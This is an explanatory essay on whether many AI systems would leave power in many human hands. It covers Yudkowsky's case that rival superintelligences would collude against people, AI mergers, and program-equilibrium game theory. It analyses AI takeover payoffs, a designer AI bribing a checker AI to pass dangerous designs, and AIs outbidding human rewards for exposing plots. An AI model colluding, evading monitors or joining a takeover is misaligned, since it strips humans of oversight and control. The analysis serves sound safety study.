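# Does a world of many AI systems leave power in many human hands?

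## Counting AI systems and counting human centres of power

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) call a world multipolar when several powerful AI systems share it and none can overrule the rest, and unipolar when one can. The terms come from the study of international relations, where the poles are states. Many people expect a multipolar world to be safer for humans because they think that if no AI dominates, nobody does, and people keep the bargaining power they have today.

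The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein define polarity by the number of artificial superintelligences, and judge tentatively that humans are less likely to lose their power if there are many. If each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, an AI that defeats all the others also has a ten per cent chance of sharing them. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will almost certainly share them, and humans may keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that a long war among the AIs could destroy humanity as a bystander.

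Other authors use "unipolar" and "multipolar" to count human centres of power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* defends a plural future by citing human history, where unipolar government is associated with totalitarianism and plural institutions have proved more resilient. The poles in that history are human institutions. In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a unipolar outcome means that a single nation controls the future. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, a "multipolar AI world" means that powers such as India, Japan and the European Union depend less on Washington and Beijing. Because the same terms cover all these cases, it is easy to move from "many AIs" to "many people with power" without noticing that the step needs an argument.

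### Models, instances and principals

A model is one trained AI system, and an instance is one running copy of it. The number of instances can far exceed the number of models. In April 2024 Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in a remark reposted by the programmer Simon Willison that tens of thousands of identical servers all load the same unchanging model file. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances.

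There are good reasons to treat those instances as separate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define an instance as a running agent with its own context, meaning the material it is working from, and treat each one as a distinct entity. Instances also share no memory, as *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* observes, and many last only long enough to finish one narrow subtask. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count AI systems separately when each runs on its own physical or virtual hardware and information moves quickly within each system but comparatively slowly between them.

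By these standards, a million copies of one model are a million systems. That count is too high for questions about power, because the copies may all have the same goals. A world is multipolar among AIs when it has several AI systems with comparable power and different goals, and none of them can overrule the rest.

An instance's goals depend partly on whom it works for. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI acts and whose instructions it is meant to follow. One instance can have several principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Claude is meant to trust them in roughly that order, though the ranking is not strict. The document also allows for one instance of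 Claude negotiating for one person against another instance that represents someone else. Counting models in that case gives one, even though the instances represent two people.

AIs can also give orders to other AIs, as when one instance divides a job among subordinate agents. An AI's principal is the first person or organisation reached by tracing its orders upwards. If there is no such person or organisation, the AI has no principal.

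An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its principals did not intend and would reject. Askell and colleagues concede that training is imperfect and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. Because this definition depends on what the principal wants, an AI that faithfully helps its owner rob the neighbours is not misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set a stricter standard for alignment, which requires an AI to share the values of humanity. The difference matters because, as Hammond and colleagues note, aligning every AI with its own user does not prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge.

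Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean cooperation among AIs in settings where it is unwanted, such as markets. A narrower meaning is more useful for asking who holds power over whom. It covers only cooperation among AIs that their principals have not authorised and that works against those principals. Under this meaning, pricing agents that fix prices on their firms' orders are not colluding, although the firms are.

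### The refusal test

An independent human centre of power is a person, firm or state that can refuse another's demand and make the refusal hold without the other's permission.

Refusal is a sensible test because it has long limited what rulers can do. Askell and colleagues observe that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that enough refusals could stop them. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. A centre of power can be a group, since an army that refuses together passes the test even though a lone soldier usually fails it because the commander can find another. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder when it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one human, but they leave open exactly when that is so.

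A world is multipolar among humans when it holds several independent human centres of power, none able to overrule the rest.

Suppose a mining company wants half the water from a town's wells. The company uses three AI agents and the town uses three hundred. The town council votes no. The company can offer more money or look for water elsewhere, but the council controls the pumps, so the water keeps running to the houses. The council therefore counts as a centre of power in relation to this company and this demand.

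The second version differs only in that the company can override the agents that run the pumps. There are still 303 agents, but the water goes to the mine even if the council votes against it. In a third version, the agents on both sides agree among themselves to ignore their owners and send the water somewhere else. Neither the council nor the company can stop them by refusing, so it no longer matters which of the two would have won.

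The answer depends on who B is and what B wants. The same council might be able to refuse the company but not the national government, or refuse demands about water but not about roads. It also depends on how long the refusal lasts. If the council gives in a week later because food has run out, it has only delayed complying. Independence therefore comes in degrees, and anyone who claims that a world has many centres of power has to specify which demands each centre could withstand, and for how long.

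### Singletons and blocs

The standard name for the unipolar case is a "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

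This definition doesn't require a machine or a dictator. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, and a world in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures have come to hold the same basic values. Another is a moral code whose followers favour one another and enforce it so well that everyone else finds it worthwhile to join. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and can contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

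A coalition can therefore be a singleton. Ten AIs, built by ten companies, could adopt one procedure for settling their disputes and jointly punish any member that breaks it. If nobody can threaten this arrangement, and it decides the major questions of tax and territory, it meets both of Bostrom's conditions, even though there are still ten AIs and they may disagree about a great deal. Similarly, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) defines "monotheism" as a single AI in control and "polytheism" as a long period with many AIs of roughly equal power, and its monotheism scenarios include one in which the leading AI may merge with its Chinese rival.

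A world with many AIs is effectively unipolar for humanity if the AIs act as one bloc toward people, so that people cannot play one against another. The AIs in such a bloc might fight each other over land and energy and still agree that no human may switch any of them off. Critch and Krueger mention an unexpected coalition of AI systems as one way humanity could lose power, though whether AIs would form one is disputed.

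### Four combinations

Critch and Krueger distinguish the two counts by giving the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second. In "single/multi" delegation, one human stakeholder hands tasks to several AIs, and in "multi/single" delegation, several stakeholders share one AI. They expect both numbers to grow soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI. The number of stakeholders would grow because outsiders want a share of control, or because the creators disagree about how to use the system. The number of AI systems would grow because the creators have reason to sell copies and rival research groups have reason to reproduce what they see.

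The table below takes three rows from their scheme. It omits the case of one human power with one AI, because there is only one of each. It adds a case in which no human delegates to the AI systems, which their scheme excludes because it assumes a human who delegates.

| AI systems | Human powers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Twenty states each command their own AIs, and each can turn down the other nineteen. |
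| Many | One | One ruler commands every AI in the army, the police and the banks, whichever company built it. |
| One | Many | Six states govern a single AI under a treaty, and each can veto what it does. |
| Many | None that counts | Rival AIs run the farms, factories and armies, and no person can stop any of them. |

An ordinary company can be in the same position as the ruler. Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent in a system and sets the rules alone, however many agents there are. They contrast this with federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and with polycentric governance, where there is no central authority and any rules come from the participants.

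The six states under their treaty form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but the world is still multipolar among humans as long as the vetoes work. If one state could secretly retrain the AI, the other five states' vetoes would be useless. The rival AIs in the bottom row can be bitterly divided, without a singleton or even a bloc among them, while people have no say.

### The links in the inference

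To get from many AIs to many independent human powers, one needs five claims:

1. There are many AI systems of comparable power.
2. The systems have different goals.
3. They do not act jointly against people.
4. Each system obeys its own principal.
5. The principals are independent of one another.

Someone who gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true if the ones above it are true should give all five together about 59 per cent (0.9 to the fifth power). The conclusion is at least that likely, because there can be many human powers for other reasons, as the treaty shows. If any of the claims is false, the number of AIs is no longer a reason to expect many human powers, though there may still be many. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own argument is about humanity as a whole, which could keep its power over AI even if one person held all of that power, so the argument does not support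 the last claim.

Measurement can settle how many comparable systems exist now, by counting developers, models, chips and users. Whether the number would last calls for a model of conflict, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein supply a simple one. The first powerful AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. Say an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15. The second AI is then ready on day 18, twelve days before the attack, and both survive. With a lag of 60 days it would be too late. These numbers only illustrate the rule; the two philosophers' provisional view is that attackers will probably have the advantage.

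The evidence on the claim about different goals comes from testing models side by side and from facts about their origins. Reid and colleagues warn of "model monoculture", in which agents share a base model, a training history or a prompt, and so share blind spots and errors. They also describe many agents making the same decision at once because they react to the same signals, which can look like a conspiracy from outside even if the agents have not communicated.

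The widest range of evidence bears on joint action by AIs against people. Researchers can use game theory to work out when AIs would be able to strike a bargain and keep it, and can draw comparisons with human groups in history that had reason to combine. They can also stage situations in which AIs have a chance to side with one another, or study what deployed systems have done unprompted. With all of this evidence, the kind of coordination found matters. Reid and colleagues distinguish open communication about strategy from tacit convergence, where agents only watch and adapt to each other, and from hidden signalling designed to escape detection.

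Tests and incidents involving a single model provide evidence about obedience, such as whether the model stops when its principal tells it to. Colluding AIs are disobedient by definition, but an AI can also disobey on its own, so a record of disobedience is weak evidence of collusion.

Determining whether principals are independent requires facts about ownership, law and supply, because two principals may rely on the same supplier or answer to the same government. It also requires applying the refusal test to actual firms and states. No experiment on a model can show whether they are independent. The Council on Foreign Relations describes middle powers trying to control their own chips, data centres and models, and doubts whether this is "more than a pipe dream".

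## The argument that many AIs would act as one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects rival AIs to act together against people once they are capable enough. He argues this in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone.

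In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines humanity living alongside twenty superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, each with a different goal. He argues that people cannot take part in the deals such AIs make, because people cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code. He concludes that the natural equilibrium is "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

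Point 35 concerns plans to make AIs police one another. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machinery and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs for danger and secretly wants paperclips. Even if the designer cannot work out what the checker wants, it can commit to giving half the universe to any agent that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. The checker can see, though humans cannot, that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

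### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has seven premises. The word in brackets gives the kind of claim each one makes.

1. Several superintelligences exist at once, and none can overrule the rest. (capability)
2. None of them values people's interests for their own sake. (misalignment)
3. Acting together, they could take what people control. (capability)
4. Each expects more from a share of what they take than from staying on people's side. (misalignment and capability)
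5. Their goals differ without being direct opposites, so some division suits them all better than fighting. (misalignment)
6. Each can predict whether the others will keep a deal. (prediction)
7. People cannot predict this about the AIs, and so cannot be party to the deal. (prediction)

Yudkowsky is not committed to the first premise. He and Nate Soares write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. The argument is meant for people who expect several AIs and find that reassuring.

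The argument depends heavily on the premise that no AI values people's interests. That premise would be false in the large population Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, because the few AIs with humanity's values would press for people's interests in any bargain. Yudkowsky defends the premise elsewhere in the list by arguing that current training offers no general way to give a system a chosen goal or to verify that the system has it.

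The argument does not require the AIs to like each other or to dislike people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that fear of being thought a thief by other AIs might not stop an AI from taking human property, because the AIs could respect each other's property and ignore people's. They compare this to how nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn.

They also suggest that AIs might come to trust one another by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves to be easier to read, or jointly overseeing the building of a third AI. People could not join in, because they could not propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell an honest proposal from a rigged one.

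*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes how very capable AIs could predict one another without inspecting each other. Good reasoners tend towards the same methods, so these AIs would come to think alike, and each could forecast the others by looking at its own conclusions. The essay compares them to two criminals who are questioned separately but know each other so well that they invent the same alibi. A third man, whom they hardly know, tells a different story and is caught. The comparison leaves out the fact that agents who reason alike will choose alike only if they also have similar goals and information, and these AIs have different goals.

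Yudkowsky supports the last premise with two other points from MIRI's list, that nobody knows what is going on inside large neural networks and that what is there is probably alien to human thinking. Yet people keep agreements with many parties whose minds they cannot read, such as foreign governments, because they can watch what the other side does and withhold something if it cheats. Being unable to read AIs' minds therefore excludes people only from deals that depend on reading them. The argument excludes people from every deal only if the AIs are also so strong that people have nothing left to withhold.

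Yudkowsky also argues that if people could read AIs' minds well enough to join their deals with one another, they would not need a set of rival AIs. They could bargain with a single AI, or build one that they knew would cooperate.

In game theory, an equilibrium is an arrangement that no player can gain by leaving on its own. One game can have several equilibria, and an alliance between people and twelve of the twenty AIs might be another, so showing that the AIs could stably exclude people does not show that they would end up doing so.

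### Merging instead of trading

Yudkowsky writes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. The most literal way to do this is a merger, in which two or more AIs agree on a mix of their goals and then replace themselves with, or bind themselves to, one agent that pursues it.

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

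AIs might avoid the agency costs too. Two AIs could build a third, check during construction that it will pursue the goal they agreed on, and give it all their information and assets. They would have to check only once, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why not wait on AI risk*, calls it implausible that all AGIs would merge into one system.

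The agreed goal is a weighted average of utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. If the two AIs have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the successor maximises

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the AIs settle by bargaining.

A goal's weight can differ from its share of the resources. Suppose each AI's utility is the fraction of all resources that goes to its goal. With w = 0.6, a unit of resources adds 0.6 if used for the first goal and 0.4 if used for the second, so the successor gives everything to the first. With w = 0.5, it has no reason to prefer one division to another. These AIs would have to draw lots for the weight or write the division itself into the deal. If utility is instead the square root of the fraction, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before,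 a weight of 0.6 gives the first goal about 69 per cent of the resources and the second about 31 per cent.

Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a message from September 2008 on the same list, describes two AIs that find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 units. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would otherwise buy 2 units, and each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of about 45 per cent. A try would then be worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, less than the 2 units the dollar would otherwise buy, so the merged AI would not try either guess. Both AIs can see beforehand that they would lose by merging. The merged AI can avoid this problem by judging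 each original AI's interests by that AI's own beliefs and, over time, giving more weight to the one whose beliefs predict better, which makes the merger partly a bet between the two.

Dai suggested that minds that cannot merge could still rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. That process might stop when only two blocs remained, since nobody would be left to act as the third party. People could still try to play the two blocs against each other.

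Dai returned to merging in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the law that kept peace among the robots also protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves.

The 2019 essay also describes a disadvantage of obedience. An AI that lets a human shut it down or change it, and whose successors have to allow the same, seemingly cannot merge with an AI that accepts no such control. The obedient AIs would then stay separate while the others combined, and the obedient ones would fall behind if coordination is a large part of competitive strength.

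The main technical objection to merging is that today's AIs are neural networks, and no part of their code specifies their goals. Critics say that without explicit utility functions to average, AIs are hardly better able to merge than two people are. AIs might learn as little from reading each other's networks as people learn about one another from brain scans. Defenders of the idea reply that AIs could find the parts of their networks that act as a utility function and train a successor on a weighted average of the outputs. Or they could negotiate a compromise and build a successor with that compromise as its goal.

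Either method requires the AIs to give a new AI exactly the goal they chose. This is the alignment problem, which people have not solved. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* assumes that superintelligences would solve it. If they had not, they would have as much reason as people do to fear the AI they were building.

### When joining a takeover pays

AIs that can make a deal with each other still need a reason to make one. In an illustrative example, two AIs each keep 2 per cent of the world's resources by serving people. A joint takeover would succeed with probability 0.15, and they would then split everything equally. If it failed, they would get nothing. Each AI's expected share from attempting the takeover is therefore 7.5 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent it keeps by serving people.

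| Value the AI puts on a share x | Serving people | Joining the takeover | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 0.02 | 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 | Join |
| √x (square root) | √0.02 ≈ 0.141 | 0.15 × √0.5 ≈ 0.106 | Refuse |

Half of everything is 25 times as much as 2 per cent, but an AI that values its share by the square root of its size counts half as only five times as good. It would therefore need at least a one-in-five chance of success before joining, while an AI that values its share in proportion to its size would need only one in 25.

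The result also depends on the other numbers. If people gave each AI 8 per cent, the pair with linear value would also refuse. If twenty AIs had 2 per cent each, an equal split would give each of them 5 per cent, and they would need a 40 per cent chance of success with linear value or about 63 per cent with square-root value. Twenty AIs might, however, be more likely to win than two. An AI that expected people to switch it off soon would have little to lose, so it would accept much worse odds.

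People could also offer a reward for exposing the plot. For a linear AI that trusts people to pay, a reward of 10 per cent is worth more than the 0.075 it expects from joining the plot. The other AI could respond by offering it 70 per cent of the world, which is worth 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. The AI making the offer would still gain, because its remaining 30 per cent is worth 0.045, more than the 0.02 it has now. *A Common-Sense Case* similarly argues, without numbers, that AIs that talk to each other far more often than to people would learn of people's offers and be able to outbid them. This version doesn't require mind-reading, but it makes an alliance against people only more likely, and people could respond by raising their offer or limiting how much the AIs communicate.

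So the argument works only if the gains are large relative to the risk. Yudkowsky has in mind AIs so capable that the risk is small. With a 90 per cent chance of success, both kinds of AI in the table would join. He accepts that relatively weak AGIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but doubts that people could use weak systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world.

The AIs' goals must also not be directly opposed. If U₂ = −U₁, the two AIs can't build a compromise, because the weighted average becomes (2w − 1)U₁. With equal weights this is always zero, so the successor has nothing to aim for, and with unequal weights it works entirely for one AI and against the other.

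### The dispute over constant-sum games

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can arrange AIs so that they do not collude. In the comments on one of his posts, Yudkowsky and several critics argued about whether AIs would be in a constant-sum game. In such a game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total however it ends, so if there are two players, anything one gains the other loses.

Yudkowsky thought that two AIs can gain from cooperating unless their utility functions are negatives of each other, or are related in some equally exotic way. He allowed that at least one of two exact opposites might have a reason to defect, but doubted that anyone could build such a pair with present methods. One critic thought that inverting a neural network's goal would be easy but unnecessary, because AIs with long-term goals picked at random would all want control of the same universe. On this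 view, their situation is already zero-sum, and any alliance lasts only until one member can overpower the others.

Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, went through the outcomes. If one AI gets the universe, it receives 1 and the other receives 0, for a total of 1. If people switch both off, each receives 0, for a total of 0. The total changes, so the game is not constant-sum. In a two-player constant-sum game, no outcome can be better than another for both players, but here both AIs would rather get rid of people and toss a coin for the universe, which is worth 0.5 to each, than be switched off.

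The critic objected that this leaves out people, the third player. If people defeat both AIs, they get the universe, and the three payoffs still add up to 1. An AI might as easily join people against the other AI as join the other AI against people. The reply was that the total shrinks if a war uses up resources or kills everyone, and that the sums no longer hold for an agent whose utility is not proportional to its share. The critic expected the losses from war to be tiny compared with what the winner would get.

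Whether the total is constant matters less than the two sides supposed. With three players, a constant total does not rule out alliances, because any two players can gain at the expense of the third. The critic's model therefore does not show that the AIs will not ally with each other. But even if two AIs can gain by cooperating, they may still choose to ally with people instead. That depends on who has the most to offer and whose promises the others can rely on.

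Beren approaches the same issue through empire-building strategy games, in which human players usually end up in two large coalitions of nearly equal strength, permanently at war. Beren thinks this is a fair model of rival AGIs that care about relative power. But these games are usually zero-sum by design, while real AIs could also care about how much material and energy they have in absolute terms. Beren suggests that they could end the stalemate by dividing the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. If people were included on the same terms, their share would depend on how much power they still held when the AIs made the deal.

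## What game theory shows about AIs that can inspect each other

Yudkowsky's argument relies on AIs being able to predict whether other AIs will keep a deal. Game theorists have studied an idealised form of this ability since the 1980s, using games in which computer programs read one another's code before they act.

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, and only once, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the left player's payoff.

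| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate makes no difference, because each player would still gain by breaking the promise.

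In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs to choose for them, where each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. In Tennenholtz's example, the program compares its own text with the other's, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

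This equilibrium is fragile. Suppose one programmer writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the texts differ, so both programs defect. An extra space in one of two otherwise identical programs would also make both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

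Looser tests of a program's text are easy to cheat. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

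Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than running the other program to see what it does. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it does not. No program can exploit FairBot by defecting against it, as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to create the same endless loop. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove the quoted statement only for each P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the statement looks harmless, and one might expect a sound system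 to be able to prove it about every P.

Suppose different people write two FairBots, program 1 and program 2. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1.

1. Program 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. Program 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
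3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half separately. So if "A and B" is provable, both halves are true.
4. Step 3 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe the sentence for this case as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". If the programs could verify the sentence, they could verify that they will cooperate, and they would then cooperate. That is what the sentence claims, so this reasoning proves it, and the programs cooperate.

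FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different proof systems. The original FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. A computer has since checked a proof of this kind of cooperation, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians.

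FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They argue that many things in the world resemble unconditional cooperators and that nobody feels bound to repay them, just as a person with a cold owes the virus nothing for not mutating into something worse. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. If people were sure to cooperate with AIs whatever the AIs did, they would get 3 with a FairBot and 0 with a PrudentBot.

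### Cooperation by simulation

The method of running the other program can also be fixed. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each also has a chance e of cooperating and ending the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after (1 − e)/e simulations on average, or 19 if e is 0.05. The last simulation cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real game.

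A player who always defects against this program gets 4 with probability e and 1 otherwise, which comes to

4e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 3e.

Cooperating would get 3 and constant defection gets 1 + 3e, so constant defection is worse if e is below 2/3. With e at 0.1, the defector gets 1.3.

Defecting only some of the time does not pay either. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. Cooperation costs the opponent 1 and the program's cooperation is worth 3 to it, so the opponent expects

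1 − q + 3[e + (1 − e)q] = 1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)q.

If e is below 2/3, this rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. The calculation assumes that the opponent is as likely to cooperate in the simulation as in the real game.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that use proof can cooperate with programs that use simulation. FairBot cooperates with the simulating program, and so does PrudentBot after a small change. None of these three programs cooperates with the one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In this game, AIs from different makers could therefore cooperate without agreeing on a method in advance.

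### Many stable outcomes

Most bargains have many possible compromises, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious one. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games, which describes every set of payoffs the players could reach in equilibrium. Any outcome the players can produce is a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the most they could get when all the others tried to hold their payoff down. Each player keeps the outcome stable by submitting a program that plays its part if all the programs match and punishes any player whose program differs.

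In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1, because a player can always defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass the test. Oesterheld gave Filan an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the constant cooperator gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the other gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The constant cooperator accepts this because it would be punished for submitting any other program and would then get at most 1. The favoured player could cooperate as little as one time in three, which would reduce the constant cooperator's payoff to 1, the most it could get under punishment.

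Inspection therefore makes more outcomes stable, including unfair ones, and the theorem gives no way of choosing among them. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would have to bargain over which outcome to reach, and reading each other's code would not settle the bargaining. Barasz and colleagues leave open how three programs that can read one another's code would divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

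AIs might also know each other's code without knowing each other's resources or plans. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information by making what each program reveals depend on the other programs.

Even when the programs are fixed, the result can be hard to foresee. Critch and colleagues compare FairBot, which defects unless it finds proof that its opponent will cooperate, with a program that cooperates unless it finds proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of the second program defect against each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though that program seems more cooperative than FairBot. This again follows from Löb's theorem. A proof that the two copies will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and they find it.

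Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do when paired with each other. After a few minutes of discussion, about 95 per cent guessed that the FairBots would fail to find a proof and would defect. In fact, they cooperate.

The kinder program's choice also depends on how long a proof it may read. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot would exploit the kinder program, but have not proved it.

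These results suggest that greater transparency does not always help AIs combine. If AIs cooperate only because they do not understand each other well enough to predict betrayal, they could stop when they learn more. The same could happen between people and AIs.

### Two players against a third

The folk theorem covers games in which every player submits a program that the others can read. People dealing with AIs may be in a different kind of game, as in the following example.

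A town sells electricity to two AIs, A and B. Each AI bids once, high or low, without seeing the other's bid. If only one bids high, it gets all the electricity, and if both bid high, they push the price up further. Unsold electricity is worthless to the town.

| A's bid | B's bid | A gets | B gets | Town gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| High | Low | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Low | High | 0 | 4 | 3 |
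| High | High | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The two AIs face the prisoner's dilemma again, with a low bid as cooperation. If they can't read each other, each bids high and the town gets 5. Now suppose they can read each other, but the town can't read them and they can't read the town. Each AI runs a FairBot that bids low if it can prove the other will bid low. Both bid low, and the town sells for 1 because refusing would leave it with nothing. Neither AI can gain by switching to a program that bids high, since the other would then bid high too.

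The three payoffs add up to 7 in every row, so this is a constant-sum game, yet the AIs gain by combining. They don't need the power to force the town to sell.

The town's main problem is that the AIs can't tell whether it would refuse. Suppose the town installs a controller with public code that cuts off the supply whenever both bids are low. Two low bids would then earn the AIs nothing, so at least one would have to bid high, and the town would get 3 or 5. This works only if the town acts before the AIs have bound themselves to bid low regardless. Reading the AIs' code would help the town less, because it would reveal the pact without changing what the town gains by refusing.

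Human firms can do something similar with public promises. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. Undercutting then wins no customers, so every seller's best choice can be to charge the monopoly price.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger bloc. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either share, which gives all three players 3, or grab, which gives the grabber 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If both share and player 1 takes nothing, each player gets 6. A lone grabber gets 11, or 8 after player 1's penalty, so the penalty alone is too small to deter grabbing. The grabber ends up worse off only if the other player also stops sharing, which, with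 the penalty, cuts the grabber's payoff to 5.

To punish the right player, player 1 has to know who cheated first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it grab, player 2 may be cheating or punishing player 3 for cheating. Player 1 could simulate both, but if each simulation starts two more, or nineteen more in a bloc of twenty, the number grows too fast for random stopping to end them all.

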